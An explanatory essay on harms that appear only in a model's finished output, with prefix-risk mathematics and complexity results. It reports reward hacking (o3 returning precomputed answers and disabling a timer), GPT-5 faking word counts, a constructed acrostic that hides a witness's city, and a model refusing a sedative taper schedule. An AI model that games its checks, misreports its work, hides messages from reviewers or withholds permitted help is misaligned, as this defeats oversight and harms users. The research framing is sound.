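# Harms visible only in a completed output during autoregressive generation

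## How a model writes an answer and how a finished answer is judged

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. People and other programs usually judge the result only when it is complete. Some answers contain completed-output harms, which a competent reader can see in the finished text but not in the request or in most of the unfinished versions that preceded it. These harms raise a practical problem, because a model may judge a text harmful after doing nothing to stop it while writing. They also raise a philosophical problem, because it is unclear whether a correct judgment afterwards shows that the model knew of the harm at the time.

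OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives a mild example from a version of GPT-5 Thinking. A user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote about tennis and put a number in brackets after each sentence, (12), (18), (12), as if it had counted. A system message then requested a report on the answer. In the report, the model went through the user's requirements one at a time and marked the word counts as not met. Nobody had corrected the model or told it anything new about the letter before it wrote the report.

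The case is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, OpenAI had trained this model to confess and rewarded its confessions only for honesty. This took up a quarter of the training, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. A model without this training might have defended its letter. Second, the fault was partly visible before the answer. The model's chain of thought, the working text that some models write before answering, already contained a remark that exact counts would be hard to ensure and that an approximation would have to do.

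A case from some months earlier does not depend on confession training. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of OpenAI's model o3. One task called for a fast program to run on a graphics chip. Instead of doing the computation, o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that would have timed the program properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably judged its cheating to be in line with what the user wanted.

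Neither the letter nor the program would hurt anyone. When the fault is a harm, and the model correctly identifies it when asked separately, this is recognition after the fact. The way a model writes helps explain how it can recognize the harm and still write the text.

### One token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages break into more pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

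Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the leading candidates are "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08). The program running the model picks one, usually by sampling, which means choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it picks "all", that word is added to the text and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

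In general, let x be the request, including any standing instructions from the developer. Let y_t be the token at position t of the answer, and y_<t the tokens before it, which form the prefix. At each step the model supplies the next-token distribution p(y_t | x, y_<t), and the probability of a whole answer of T tokens is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_<T)

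Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, call this the autoregressive factorisation, and autoregressive generation is writing in this order. The equation is an identity of probability theory that holds for any way of producing texts, so it does not by itself prevent a model from accounting for how a text might end. A model with perfect next-token probabilities would weight each token correctly given its possible endings. But autoregressive generation does require the model to commit to each token before generating the next.

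The person running the model can adjust how it chooses tokens with a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the choice on the likeliest tokens, and a high one spreads it out. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Baptista and colleagues point out that greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer as a whole, because a less likely token now may lead to a much likelier text later. Checking every possible answer is infeasible, since a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens allows 10^400 different answers of a hundred tokens. Beam search is a compromise that compares short runs of tokens before choosing one, which takes more computation than greedy decoding.

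None of these methods changes text that has already been generated. The generation loop adds a token, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the response. Baptista and colleagues note that greedy decoding leaves past elements of the sequence unchanged, and the same is true of ordinary sampling. A model can write that its last paragraph was mistaken, but that paragraph remains in the response and in the input for every later token. A chain of thought lets the model try out a plan before the answer begins, but the model cannot revise earlier tokens there either.

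There are exceptions outside ordinary generation. Some researchers have trained models to use a reset token, which discards the text so far. Diffusion language models, an emerging alternative, work on an entire sequence at once. An operator can also discard a finished answer and ask for another, but the operator makes that decision outside the generation loop.

### Hidden states, probes and safety training

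The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list through many layers before it outputs probabilities for the next token. These lists, called hidden states, represent what the model has read and written so far. In the usual design, a rule called causal attention lets the computation at each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The hidden state at the fifth token therefore cannot record which sixth token followed, but it can contain whatever makes some sixth tokens more likely than others, and possibly a good deal about what the rest of the answer is likely to contain.

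Researchers read hidden states with probes. *Probing / interpretability* (Iyyer, 2024) describes training a classifier on a model's representations to predict some property of the text, without further training the model itself. *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability*, a course page from Bau Lab, uses the example sentence "This movie was terrible". The hidden state at layer 8 is a list h of 768 numbers. The probe computes W·h + b, where W and b are learned from labelled examples, and returns "negative sentiment" with 98% confidence. A probe for harmfulness differs only in its labels. The page also gives the standard warning that a probe's success shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the hidden state, but not whether the model uses it. To find that out, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by altering the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

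Safety training comes after a model has learned to predict the next token across an enormous body of general text, much of it from the web. That first stage does not specifically train the model to refuse requests. Developers then train it on example instructions with suitable responses, some of which are refusals. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a user asks how to obtain someone's social security number, and the assistant replies that doing so without consent is illegal and that it cannot help. The model learns to predict this response token by token, with the instruction as context.

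Preference training comes next. A person or another model picks the better of two candidate responses to the same request. In another of the textbook's examples, a parent going to the cinema wants the assistant to pretend to be the parent and chat with a daughter at home. The preferred response declines and suggests a babysitter, while the rejected one cheerfully asks for the girl's name. Training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, so the model also learns from examples of what not to write. This training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness known as shallow safety alignment.

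### The writer and the judge

The judge of a finished answer can be a person, another model, or the model that wrote it. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, search o3's transcripts for cheating, then had people review what it flagged. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to both write and judge responses, and trains it using its verdicts on its own responses.

A language model judges an answer using the same loop it uses to write one. Jurafsky and Martin show how to turn a judgement into next-token prediction. They give the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If the sentence is replaced with an answer and sentiment with harmfulness, the model that wrote the answer can also judge it, with no change to its weights, the numbers set by training. Any difference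 in behaviour must then come from three differences between the tasks, which are the text the model is given, the computation it performs on that text and the question it has to answer.

The judge has the whole answer, while the model generating token t has only the request and the tokens before t. The rest of the answer does not exist yet, and from most points it could still go several ways. This difference shrinks as the answer grows, and near the end the model has almost all the text that the judge will have. Missing text is therefore a good explanation for why a model wrote an innocent-looking opening, but a poor explanation for why it continued for three paragraphs after the harm became plain.

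The difference in computation is less obvious. A judge makes a fresh pass over the text, and how much that adds depends on whether the question about harm comes before or after the answer. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), the judge's instructions come before the response, so the model computes every hidden state over the response with the question already in its context. METR and OpenAI put their questions after the answer. If everything before the question is unchanged, causal attention makes the hidden states over the answer the same as they were during writing, and the new computation happens only at the tokens of the question and the verdict. That can still be a lot of computation. The judge in the 2026 paper has to write an explanation before its verdict, and each token of the explanation takes another run through the network, which can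 use the results of the previous runs. The model writing an answer gets no comparable extra computation between one token and the next unless it generates additional tokens for it.

Finally, the judge's explicit task is to assess harm, while the writer's is to continue the text. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) instructs the judge to score from 1 to 5 how much harm a response could do "if read, believed, or acted upon by a user", and to consider nothing else. Harm can affect the writer's next-token probabilities, and safety training exists to make sure it does, but only alongside everything else that makes a continuation likely. OpenAI describes the same contrast in its training, where the main answer is rewarded for correctness, style, helpfulness, compliance and safety together, and the confession only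 for honesty.

Adding a warning to the request does not necessarily close this gap. On another task, METR appended instructions to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack (exploit the scoring), and ran o3 20 times with each. The instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still described a plan to cheat in most runs. A warning is just more text for the model to condition on as it writes, whereas a judge has to answer a question about the finished output.

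Most comparisons between a writer and a judge change the text, the computation and the question at once, so the results are hard to interpret. If a model writes something harmful and later judges it harmful, the rest of the text may have revealed the harm, the extra computation may have uncovered it, or the model may have had the information it needed while writing but not been asked for it. Experiments can partly separate these explanations. Stopping the writer halfway and asking about the prefix holds the text fixed while adding a question and some computation. Reading the writer's hidden states with a probe adds neither text nor a question for the model to answer, but the result also depends on how the probe was trained.

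A judge can also be wrong. METR compared two ways of finding cheating in a set of runs by an earlier Claude model: review by another model and a search for suspiciously high scores. Both methods caught the same two cases, the reviewing model caught two more, and the search caught one more. Both also raised many false alarms. The confession-trained GPT-5 Thinking did better on OpenAI's tests, which were designed to provoke misbehaviour. Cases in which it broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. OpenAI attributes most of these misses to confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model had not detected, and reviewing the answer again with a direct question will not always resolve that confusion.

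Judges matter to the writer because their verdicts feed back into training, and there too they usually concern whole answers. In the formulation of Baptista and colleagues, preference training by reinforcement learning looks for the model that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · D(model, reference model)

Here r(y) is the reward for a complete sequence, E is its average over the sequences the model produces, D measures how far the model has drifted from the version before this training, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The reward function takes the finished sequence and returns one number. Ding and colleagues likewise reward each response as a whole, based on the model's judgment of all of it. The reward comes after the last token and does not indicate where the answer went wrong, so a harmful final paragraph and the harmless opening before it receive the same score.

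## When harm belongs to the whole text and not to any part of it

Some answers are harmful as a whole even though no single part of them is. Distinguishing them from other harmful answers requires three definitions, which all assume a competent reader and a policy, meaning a stated rule about what counts as harmful. Let h(x, y) be 1 if the reader, applying the policy, would judge the finished answer y to the request x harmful, and 0 otherwise.

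In this notation, a completed-output harm has h(x, y) = 1, although the same reader would object to neither the request nor most prefixes. The onset of visible harm is the earliest position t at which the reader, given x and the first t tokens (written y_≤t), would judge the text harmful. The reader knows that the text is unfinished but judges only what is there. Prefix risk is the probability that the finished answer will be harmful if the model continues as it normally would:

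V(x, y_≤t) = P(h(x, Y) = 1 | x, y_≤t)

Here Y is the finished answer, most of which the model may not have written yet. Onset depends on the text and its reader, but prefix risk also depends on the model, so two models that continue the same prefix can have very different risks.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) illustrates the difference between onset and prefix risk with the opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". The sentence may turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A reader has nothing to object to yet, so there is no onset, but the prefix risk could already be high if the model readily provides procedures.

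Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, used both ideas to label training data for a streaming monitor, a separate classifier that judges an answer while a model is still writing it. The team had several language models continue each prefix many ways and had a classifier judge the results. If at least 85% of the continuations came out unsafe or controversial, a judge model then decided whether the prefix was unsafe in its current state, without guessing at what would follow. The first token to pass both tests marked the start of the harm. The team added the judge because a harmless token can have mostly harmful continuations when the models writing them are prone to harm. (Since several models wrote the continuations, the 85% is not the prefix risk of any one of them.)

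Lenin and colleagues define onset a little differently, as the first character of the earliest span that makes the response unsafe. A reader has to read past that character to see the harm. In a one-line instruction the extra distance is too short to matter much, but in a copied page it is most of the page.

### Three classes of harm

Some harm is evident in the request. If a user asks for arson techniques and the model tends to comply, a reader can foresee a harmful answer before the model generates the first token. Lenin and colleagues point out that the request does not determine whether the answer will be harmful, because the model may refuse or explain how investigators study fires. But the request supplies much of the answer's meaning. Whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for.

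Other harm appears at an identifiable point in the answer. A harmless question about the toxicity of pesticides might receive several harmless paragraphs and then a synthesis route. Or an answer might open by declining to help and then explain how people generally do it anyway, and the harm begins at that explanation. A reader could show someone else only the harmful passage and the request, and expect the same objection.

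In the remaining class, the harm exists only in a combination of parts, each of which would pass on its own. Tone is a mild analogue. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) give the example "he's got some attitude!", which sounds snarky although no single token makes it so. They study properties that only a classifier of the whole sequence can detect. When that classifier is a neural network, they know of no efficient way to update its output for a prefix by processing only the next token.

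A harm of combination usually still has an onset, at the position where the model writes the last necessary part. The token there may be harmless by itself, and if the model had written the parts in a different order, the onset would have fallen on a different part. The classes can also overlap, since a user may ask outright for a harmful combination, which makes the harm evident in the request.

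### Five hard cases

In June 2026 a court in Munich ruled on a false accusation of this sort. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had tied two local publishing companies to subscription traps and fraudulent schemes. The summaries described the conduct of real shady companies, but the publishers had no connection to them. In a pending US case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the author and television producer James Keene alleges that Google falsely described him as serving a life sentence for the murders of three women. The allegations remain unproven.

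Suppose a generated biography falsely says that a named person was sentenced to life in prison for murder. The name alone harms nobody, and the description is true of some people. The harm begins when the text joins the two, which would happen at the name if the crime came first. A reader could hardly foresee it from the biography's opening, since most sentences that start with a name go on to say something true. Even when the harm begins, the reader has to know or check that the claim is false, because a false report of a conviction looks the same as a true one.

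Security flaws in programs also often depend on several pieces of code together. *VULPO* (2025) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel (CVE-2025-21982) in which one function gets a piece of text from a helper function and uses it without checking that the helper returned anything. The helper relies on a third function that can return nothing when memory runs out. Given only the first function, the small model Qwen3-4B consistently classified such code as safe. It identified the missing check when it was also given the code for the other two functions.

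This dependence on distant code is common. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a larger model 138 functions with known flaws, each with a summary of the flaw. The model classified 99 of them (71.7%) as needing evidence from elsewhere in the program for a correct verdict. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports the same dependence in all 151 cases of an earlier sample. The difference may come partly from the summaries, which could make a function look easier to judge than it is. Both samples consist of known flaws in existing software, so neither figure measures how often programs written by a language model contain such flaws.

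The 2024 study also looked at 90 functions with no known flaw. For 82 of them, the researchers could invent surrounding code that would make the function dangerous, so a reader who objected to every function that other code could make unsafe would object to nearly all of them. Whether a reader can foresee a particular flaw depends on what the reader knows. A kernel programmer familiar with the helper can object at the unchecked use, while someone else has to wait for the helper's code. Sometimes even an expert has to wait. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in the communications library PJSIP, where a function reads a character without checking whether it has passed the end of the available data. That is acceptable if every caller does the checking, so nobody can tell whether the function is flawed until the model has written the callers.

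Copying differs from both because the parts are all alike and the harm depends on how many there are. Cooper (2026) writes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to show that a model has reproduced memorised text. Shorter matches may be coincidence. Cooper's invented example is "two cups on the table", which any fluent writer might produce. Cooper criticises a paper that counted five-word matches and reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The request also matters, because a match is no evidence of memorisation if the user pasted in the first line of a novel and asked the model to repeat it.

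If a policy adopted the 50-token standard, the onset would be at the fiftieth token, even if that token were only a comma. Under the definition that Lenin and colleagues use, the onset would be at the first token. A reader who knows the book could foresee the copying after a sentence or so, well before the fiftieth token.

Harm from an omitted warning is harder to locate in a text, because the warning isn't there. The case report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that context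 matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The answer is dangerous because it omits the warning that nobody should eat bromide, and the next sentence could have supplied that warning at any point before the answer ended. Strictly, the onset of harm is therefore at the special token that ends the response. *Kelp* (2025), which describes a streaming monitor, assumes that once a prefix is unsafe, later tokens should not make it safe again. This suits a system meant to stop at the first sign of harm, but it fits omissions badly. If a reader judges each prefix as a complete answer, the prefix that ends with the suggestion of bromide is unsafe, and a warning in the next sentence makes the answer safe.

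*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases that general physicians had sent to specialists, and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Some omissions can be predicted early in a response. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) posed as a patient who had ten days of a sedative left, could not get more, and asked how to taper off it safely. All five graded responses from Claude Opus warned against stopping abruptly and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused to give a tapering schedule, and the evaluation scored each as a harm of omission. Once a response has refused, the finished text will probably lack the schedule, although the model could still give one later in the response.

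In the last case, which is constructed, a protected witness lives in Oslo and a model writes four sentences of gardening advice: "Onions keep best in a dry shed. Slugs avoid copper tape. Lettuce bolts in hot weather. Only water in the evening." The first letters of the sentences spell the city's name. The meaning of the sentences contributes nothing to the harm, and changing "Lettuce" to "Spinach" would undo it. A reader who knows to check first letters could guess the city after three sentences, but a reader who doesn't may approve the finished text without finding any point at which it becomes harmful.

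### How prefix risk moves

Made-up numbers for the false accusation show how prefix risk behaves. A model names a real person with probability 0.5 and, if it does, alleges an invented crime with probability 0.1. Without the name, there is no harm. The example treats each choice as a single step, although in practice each would take several tokens.

At the start, V = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. V rises to 0.10 if the model writes the name and falls to 0 if it does not. After the name, V becomes 1 if the model makes the allegation and 0 if it does not. In the harmful answer, V goes from 0.05 to 0.10 to 1. For a plainly harmful request that the model answers willingly, V might already be 0.9 before the first token.

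Averaging the possible next values, weighted by the model's own probabilities, always gives the present value. At the start the average is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. After the name it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10. In general, where v runs over every token the model might write next,

Σ_v p(v | x, y_≤t) × V(x, y_≤t, v) = V(x, y_≤t)

This follows from the law of total probability. Each term is the probability of writing v and then ending in harm, and since the model writes exactly one next token, the terms add up to the current probability of ending in harm. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The risk can jump at any token, but its expected change is zero because the tokens that would lower it offset those that would raise it. The equality holds only if the model keeps sampling as it normally would. If a user prefills the opening of the answer, or an operator changes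 the temperature partway, V can rise without an offsetting chance of a fall.

Suppose an operator stops any answer whose prefix risk V reaches 0.5. This rule stops the willing answer to the harmful request before it has any text. It stops the other answer only after the model has written the accusation, because V jumps from 0.10 to 1 at that point. With a threshold of 0.10, the operator would stop that answer at the name, but nine out of ten answers stopped there would have ended harmlessly. A better estimate of V would not help, since these values are already exact.

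The same equality limits how often such surprises happen. The tokens that would make harm certain cannot have a total probability greater than the current V, so an answer can go from low risk to harm only through an unlikely choice. A million answers that start with V at 0.05 would still contain about 50,000 accusations.

A model with exact values of V could use them to steer generation. Ahmed and colleagues derive a formula that multiplies each next-token probability by the chance of a desired ending after that token and divides it by the chance before it. Steering towards harmless endings changes the probability of the name from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.47, and the probability of the allegation from 0.1 to 0. So even with exact values, the model would name the person almost as often as before and would avoid the harm at the last step. Computing V exactly is infeasible in practice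 because it requires summing over every possible continuation.

Copying produces a different curve. Suppose a model has begun a memorised passage, gets each further token right with probability 0.99, and cannot resume the match after a mistake. After t matching tokens, V = 0.99^(50−t), which is about 0.61 after the first token, 0.82 after the thirtieth and 0.99 after the forty-ninth. Because V is already above 0.5 after the first token, the 0.5 threshold stops this answer 49 tokens before its onset.

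For the gardening advice, the curve depends on why the model is writing it. If the letters spell the city by accident, V stays low until late in the message. If the model has learned to leak addresses in this way, V may be close to 1 from the first word. The text and its onset are the same in both cases.

### Whose reader, and whose policy

A kernel programmer sees the missing check earlier than a novice does, and only a reader who looks at first letters sees the city. One could object that onset is therefore a property of the reader, or of whoever wrote the policy, and tells us little about the text.

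The Qwen Team found that human annotators agreed poorly on the exact token at which a response became unsafe, so it asked them to identify the sentence instead and dropped the samples on which they still disagreed. It also added a "controversial" label for content that reasonable policies treat differently. Counting such content as unsafe matched the labels better in one public dataset of requests, while counting it as safe matched them better in another.

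Evaluators can also disagree about whether a finished answer is harmful. In Gringras's study, one evaluation found some harm of omission in 551 responses, but a second AI judge with a different rubric scored 477 of them (86.6%) as having none. Two physicians who applied the second judge's rubric to a sample of 100 responses agreed with that judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. This suggests that the disagreement came more from the rubric than from any lack of skill in the judge.

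Courts also have to decide which reader to judge a text by. Google argued in Munich that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. As Connor reports, the judges held that the overview was a self-contained statement that gave the reader no sign it was unreliable. Google said it would appeal. For copying, US law asks whether two works are substantially similar, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that federal appeals courts in different regions can test for this differently. The length at which an answer counts as substantially similar could therefore vary by region.

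Any claim about onset is therefore relative to a reader and a policy, which must be stated, but this doesn't make the claim arbitrary. The physicians who rated possible actions for Wu and colleagues used a common scale and reached 95.5% concordance on which actions were appropriate or inappropriate. That is encouraging, though the measure allowed some spread between their ratings, and they were judging separate medical actions, not positions in a text. Prefix risk is similarly relative because h depends on the policy. But the averaging property holds for any fixed h, so a stricter policy changes the values of V without making them tend to rise.

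A more skilled reader does not always place the onset of harm earlier. A nurse reading about overdose thresholds, for example, may see ordinary clinical information where a layperson sees a danger. Hindsight tends to move the onset earlier, because someone who has read the whole answer can trace the harm back to a sentence that looked innocent at first. Any comparison between what a model wrote and what it later judged harmful must therefore apply the same policy to the prefix and the finished text, and the reader who judges the prefix must not have seen the ending. If a researcher applies a lenient rule to the prefixes and a strict one to the finished text, the harm will seem to appear only at the end, whatever the model wrote.

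The objection still largely applies to omitted warnings and hidden messages. Competent people can disagree about how much warning an answer should include, or about whether anyone should be expected to check first letters. For such answers, a range of onsets may be more accurate than a single position.

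## Why a text can be easy to judge and its ending hard to foresee

Even with a settled policy, a reader may be unable to tell how an unfinished answer will end. Sometimes the model has yet to make the random choices that will decide the ending. At other times the text so far already determines the ending, but working it out would take too much computation.

The false accusation is undetermined in this sense. Once the model has written the name, it makes the allegation with probability 0.1. Someone studying the prefix can at best learn that probability, because the outcome depends on a random draw that hasn't happened yet.

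An ending can be hard to foresee even when the beginning fully determines it. One example is a text that gives a number and then its two prime factors, smaller one first. If the text begins "8,633 =", the only correct ending is "89 × 97". Most people would need a few minutes to find that ending but only a few seconds to check it. With primes of several hundred digits each, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no known method recovers them from the product in a practical time. The difficulty also depends on the order of writing, since someone who picks the primes first can easily multiply them to get the number.

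An ending can also be hard to foresee because of both chance and the computation required. The model's probabilities determine the prefix risk V exactly, even when the ending is still open, but V is a sum over every possible continuation and may be very hard to compute.

### The exact rule for avoiding harm

If a model had the exact value of V for every prefix, it could write as it normally would but never produce a harmful answer. The rule for this is the steering formula of Ahmed and colleagues, which takes only a few steps to derive.

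The probability that the model writes token v next and then ends harmlessly is p(v | x, y_≤t) × (1 − V(x, y_≤t, v)). The probability that it ends harmlessly by any route is 1 − V(x, y_≤t). Dividing one by the other gives the probability of v among the harmless endings alone:

p_safe(v | x, y_≤t) = p(v | x, y_≤t) × (1 − V(x, y_≤t, v)) / (1 − V(x, y_≤t))

A token that leaves the risk unchanged keeps its probability. One that raises the risk becomes less likely, and one that makes harm certain gets a probability of zero. The new probabilities still add up to 1, because the average of V over the possible next tokens equals its present value.

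In the false-accusation example, where V starts at 0.05, the rule lowers the chance of naming the person only from 0.5 to about 0.474, but it lowers the chance of the allegation to 0.

When we multiply the rule out over a whole answer, the intermediate values of 1 − V cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Each harmless answer's new probability is its old one divided by 0.95, the chance at the start that the answer will be harmless. Harmful answers get probability zero, and the probabilities of the harmless ones stay in the same proportion to one another.

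An operator can get this same distribution without computing V. The model finishes its answer, a judge reads it, and the operator discards any harmful answer and starts again. With V at 0.05, this takes about 1.05 attempts on average. If only one answer in a million were harmless, it would take a million. A reliable judge of finished texts can therefore replace prediction and add little compute, provided that harmless answers are not rare.

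### A puzzle that is easy to check

When acceptable answers are rare, the exact rule needs values of V that may be out of reach. A small puzzle in logic shows why. Let A1 to A4 be variables that are each true (1) or false (0), and take the formula

(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)

The digits 1101 satisfy the formula, as anyone can confirm by substituting them. Suppose a model writes four digits at random, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the text is acceptable only if the digits satisfy the formula. Of the 16 possible texts, 11 are acceptable. These include all eight that start with 1 but only three of the eight that start with 0. The exact rule therefore raises the probability of starting with 1 from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1 / (11/16), or about 0.73.

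Calculating that figure required counting the solutions. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 possible texts, and nobody knows a method of counting solutions that stays fast for every formula. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, use a very similar construction to prove that exact steering is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. In their version, the model ends its text early if the digits satisfy the formula, so the condition is just that the text has a certain length.

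Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) show in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that for some sets of strings, under a standard assumption about computation, training cannot do the counting in advance and store the results in the model's parameters. Their set contains every string that consists of a formula followed by digits that satisfy it. Checking whether a string belongs to the set takes polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length. Each string of length n in the set gets a weight of (1/3)^(n+1), and every other string gets zero. The weights have a finite total, so dividing each weight by that total produces a probability distribution. Under this distribution, all solutions to a given formula are equally likely.

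The proof shows that a model with the right next-symbol probabilities could decide whether any formula has a solution. Given a formula φ, Lin and colleagues build a second formula φ′ with one extra variable at the front. φ′ is satisfied if all its variables are 0, or if the first is 1 and the rest satisfy φ. The all-zero solution always exists, so the model always has something correct to write after φ′. The correct probability of 1 as the first symbol after φ′ is above zero exactly when φ has a solution.

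For the four-variable formula, φ′ has 12 solutions, of which 11 start with 1, so the correct probability that the first symbol is 1 is 11/12. If φ had no solution, that probability would be 0. Anyone who knew this one next-symbol probability could therefore tell whether φ has a solution, which may otherwise require a search through every assignment.

That question, known as SAT, is among the hardest in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with the help of an advice string. The string may differ for each input length, but its own length may grow only polynomially. It corresponds to the model's trained weights. Finding it may have taken any amount of data and computation, so the theorem applies however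 well the developers train the model. If the assumption holds, they cannot keep the model's size and its time per token polynomial and still get every next-symbol probability right.

Most complexity theorists believe the assumption, but no one has proved it. The closest recent progress came in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this problem was long considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The proofs show that the permanent, a sum with one term for every way of pairing a matrix's rows with its columns, has no polynomial-size circuit built only from additions and multiplications. Ordinary programs can also use other operations, and according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it is still unknown whether they can compute such counting functions in polynomial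 time.

Lin and colleagues prove that for some distributions, approximating every next-symbol probability to within a constant factor is as infeasible as computing it exactly, even if the model can use randomness. This holds even when every string has positive probability, as in ordinary language models. They also show that for some easily checked sets, any compact autoregressive model that gives every valid string positive probability will rank an invalid string at least as high as a valid one.

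### Scoring whole texts and hiding the working

Lin and colleagues describe several ways around the theorem, each with a drawback. One is to give each complete text a score, as energy-based models do, instead of computing next-symbol probabilities. A program that checks the digits against the formula already does this. Sampling then becomes hard, because turning scores into probabilities requires adding up the scores of all possible texts.

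Another option is to let the model write hidden symbols before the visible ones. In the primes example, the model would choose 89 and 97 privately, multiply them, and then write "8,633 = 89 × 97". The hidden symbols have to come first, since Lin and colleagues show that adding them after the visible text gives the model no extra power. However, hidden symbols make the probability of a visible text hard to compute, because many different hidden texts could have led to it.

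Private reasoning before an answer can serve as a hidden draft of this kind, but it solves the problem only when the model chooses the puzzle. If the user's request already contains the 600-digit product or the 300-variable formula, the model has to work forwards from the puzzle to its solution. Under the same assumption, no draft of polynomial length would let it solve every formula.

The last way around this problem is to use a lookup table that stores the right probabilities for every prefix. Such a table can represent any distribution over texts up to a given length, but its size grows exponentially with that length.

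### Every judge has a matching writer

A later result seems to suggest the opposite. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that for each whole-sequence model, exactly one autoregressive model assigns the same probabilities to answers, and vice versa. The proof assumes that answers have a maximum length and that every answer has positive probability.

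A whole-sequence model gives each finished answer a score R(x, y) and makes its probability proportional to exp R(x, y). To write the same answers one token at a time, a model can score each possible next token v by

q(s, v) = r(s, v) + L(s, v)

Here s is the request plus the prefix, and r(s, v) is what token v itself adds to the total score. L(s, v) is the lookahead term, the logarithm of the sum of exp q over all tokens that could come after v, or zero if v ends the answer. The probability of v is proportional to exp q(s, v). The equation for q is a case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. It has to be solved backwards from the ends of the answers, because each value of L depends on the values of q one step later.

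The false accusation shows what L does. Let r be the logarithm of the model's usual probability for each token, with a penalty that reduces the weight of any answer containing the allegation to a hundredth. Then exp L is 0.9 + 0.1/100 = 0.901 after the name, and 1 if the model leaves the name out. The probability of the name becomes 0.5 × 0.901 / 0.9505, or about 0.474, and the probability of the allegation after it falls to about 0.001. As the penalty grows without limit, exp L after the name approaches 0.90, which is 1 − V, and the soft Bellman equation becomes the exact rule for avoiding harm.

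In preference training, the reward usually arrives only after the last token. Blondel and colleagues point out that the ideal solution is a whole-sequence model that multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward. The matching autoregressive model makes the right adjustment at every token, even though nobody labelled the token where the harm began. In the example, nearly all of the correction falls on the allegation rather than the name. So rewarding whole answers does not in principle prevent a model from learning where to change course.

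Turning an autoregressive model into a whole-sequence one takes work proportional to the length of the text, but the reverse takes work that grows exponentially with length. *Why Energy-Based Models?*, a draft post by Miranda (2026), compares normalising probabilities one token at a time with normalising them once over all possible sequences. For 100-token answers and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the first method takes 100 sums of 10,000 terms each, and the second takes a single sum of 10^400 terms.

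The two results are compatible because Blondel and colleagues prove only that the right lookahead function exists, treating q as an enormous table with an entry for every prefix and next token. Lin and colleagues also allow essentially this lookup table, and their theorem limits what a model can compute when it has to replace the table with a network of reasonable size.

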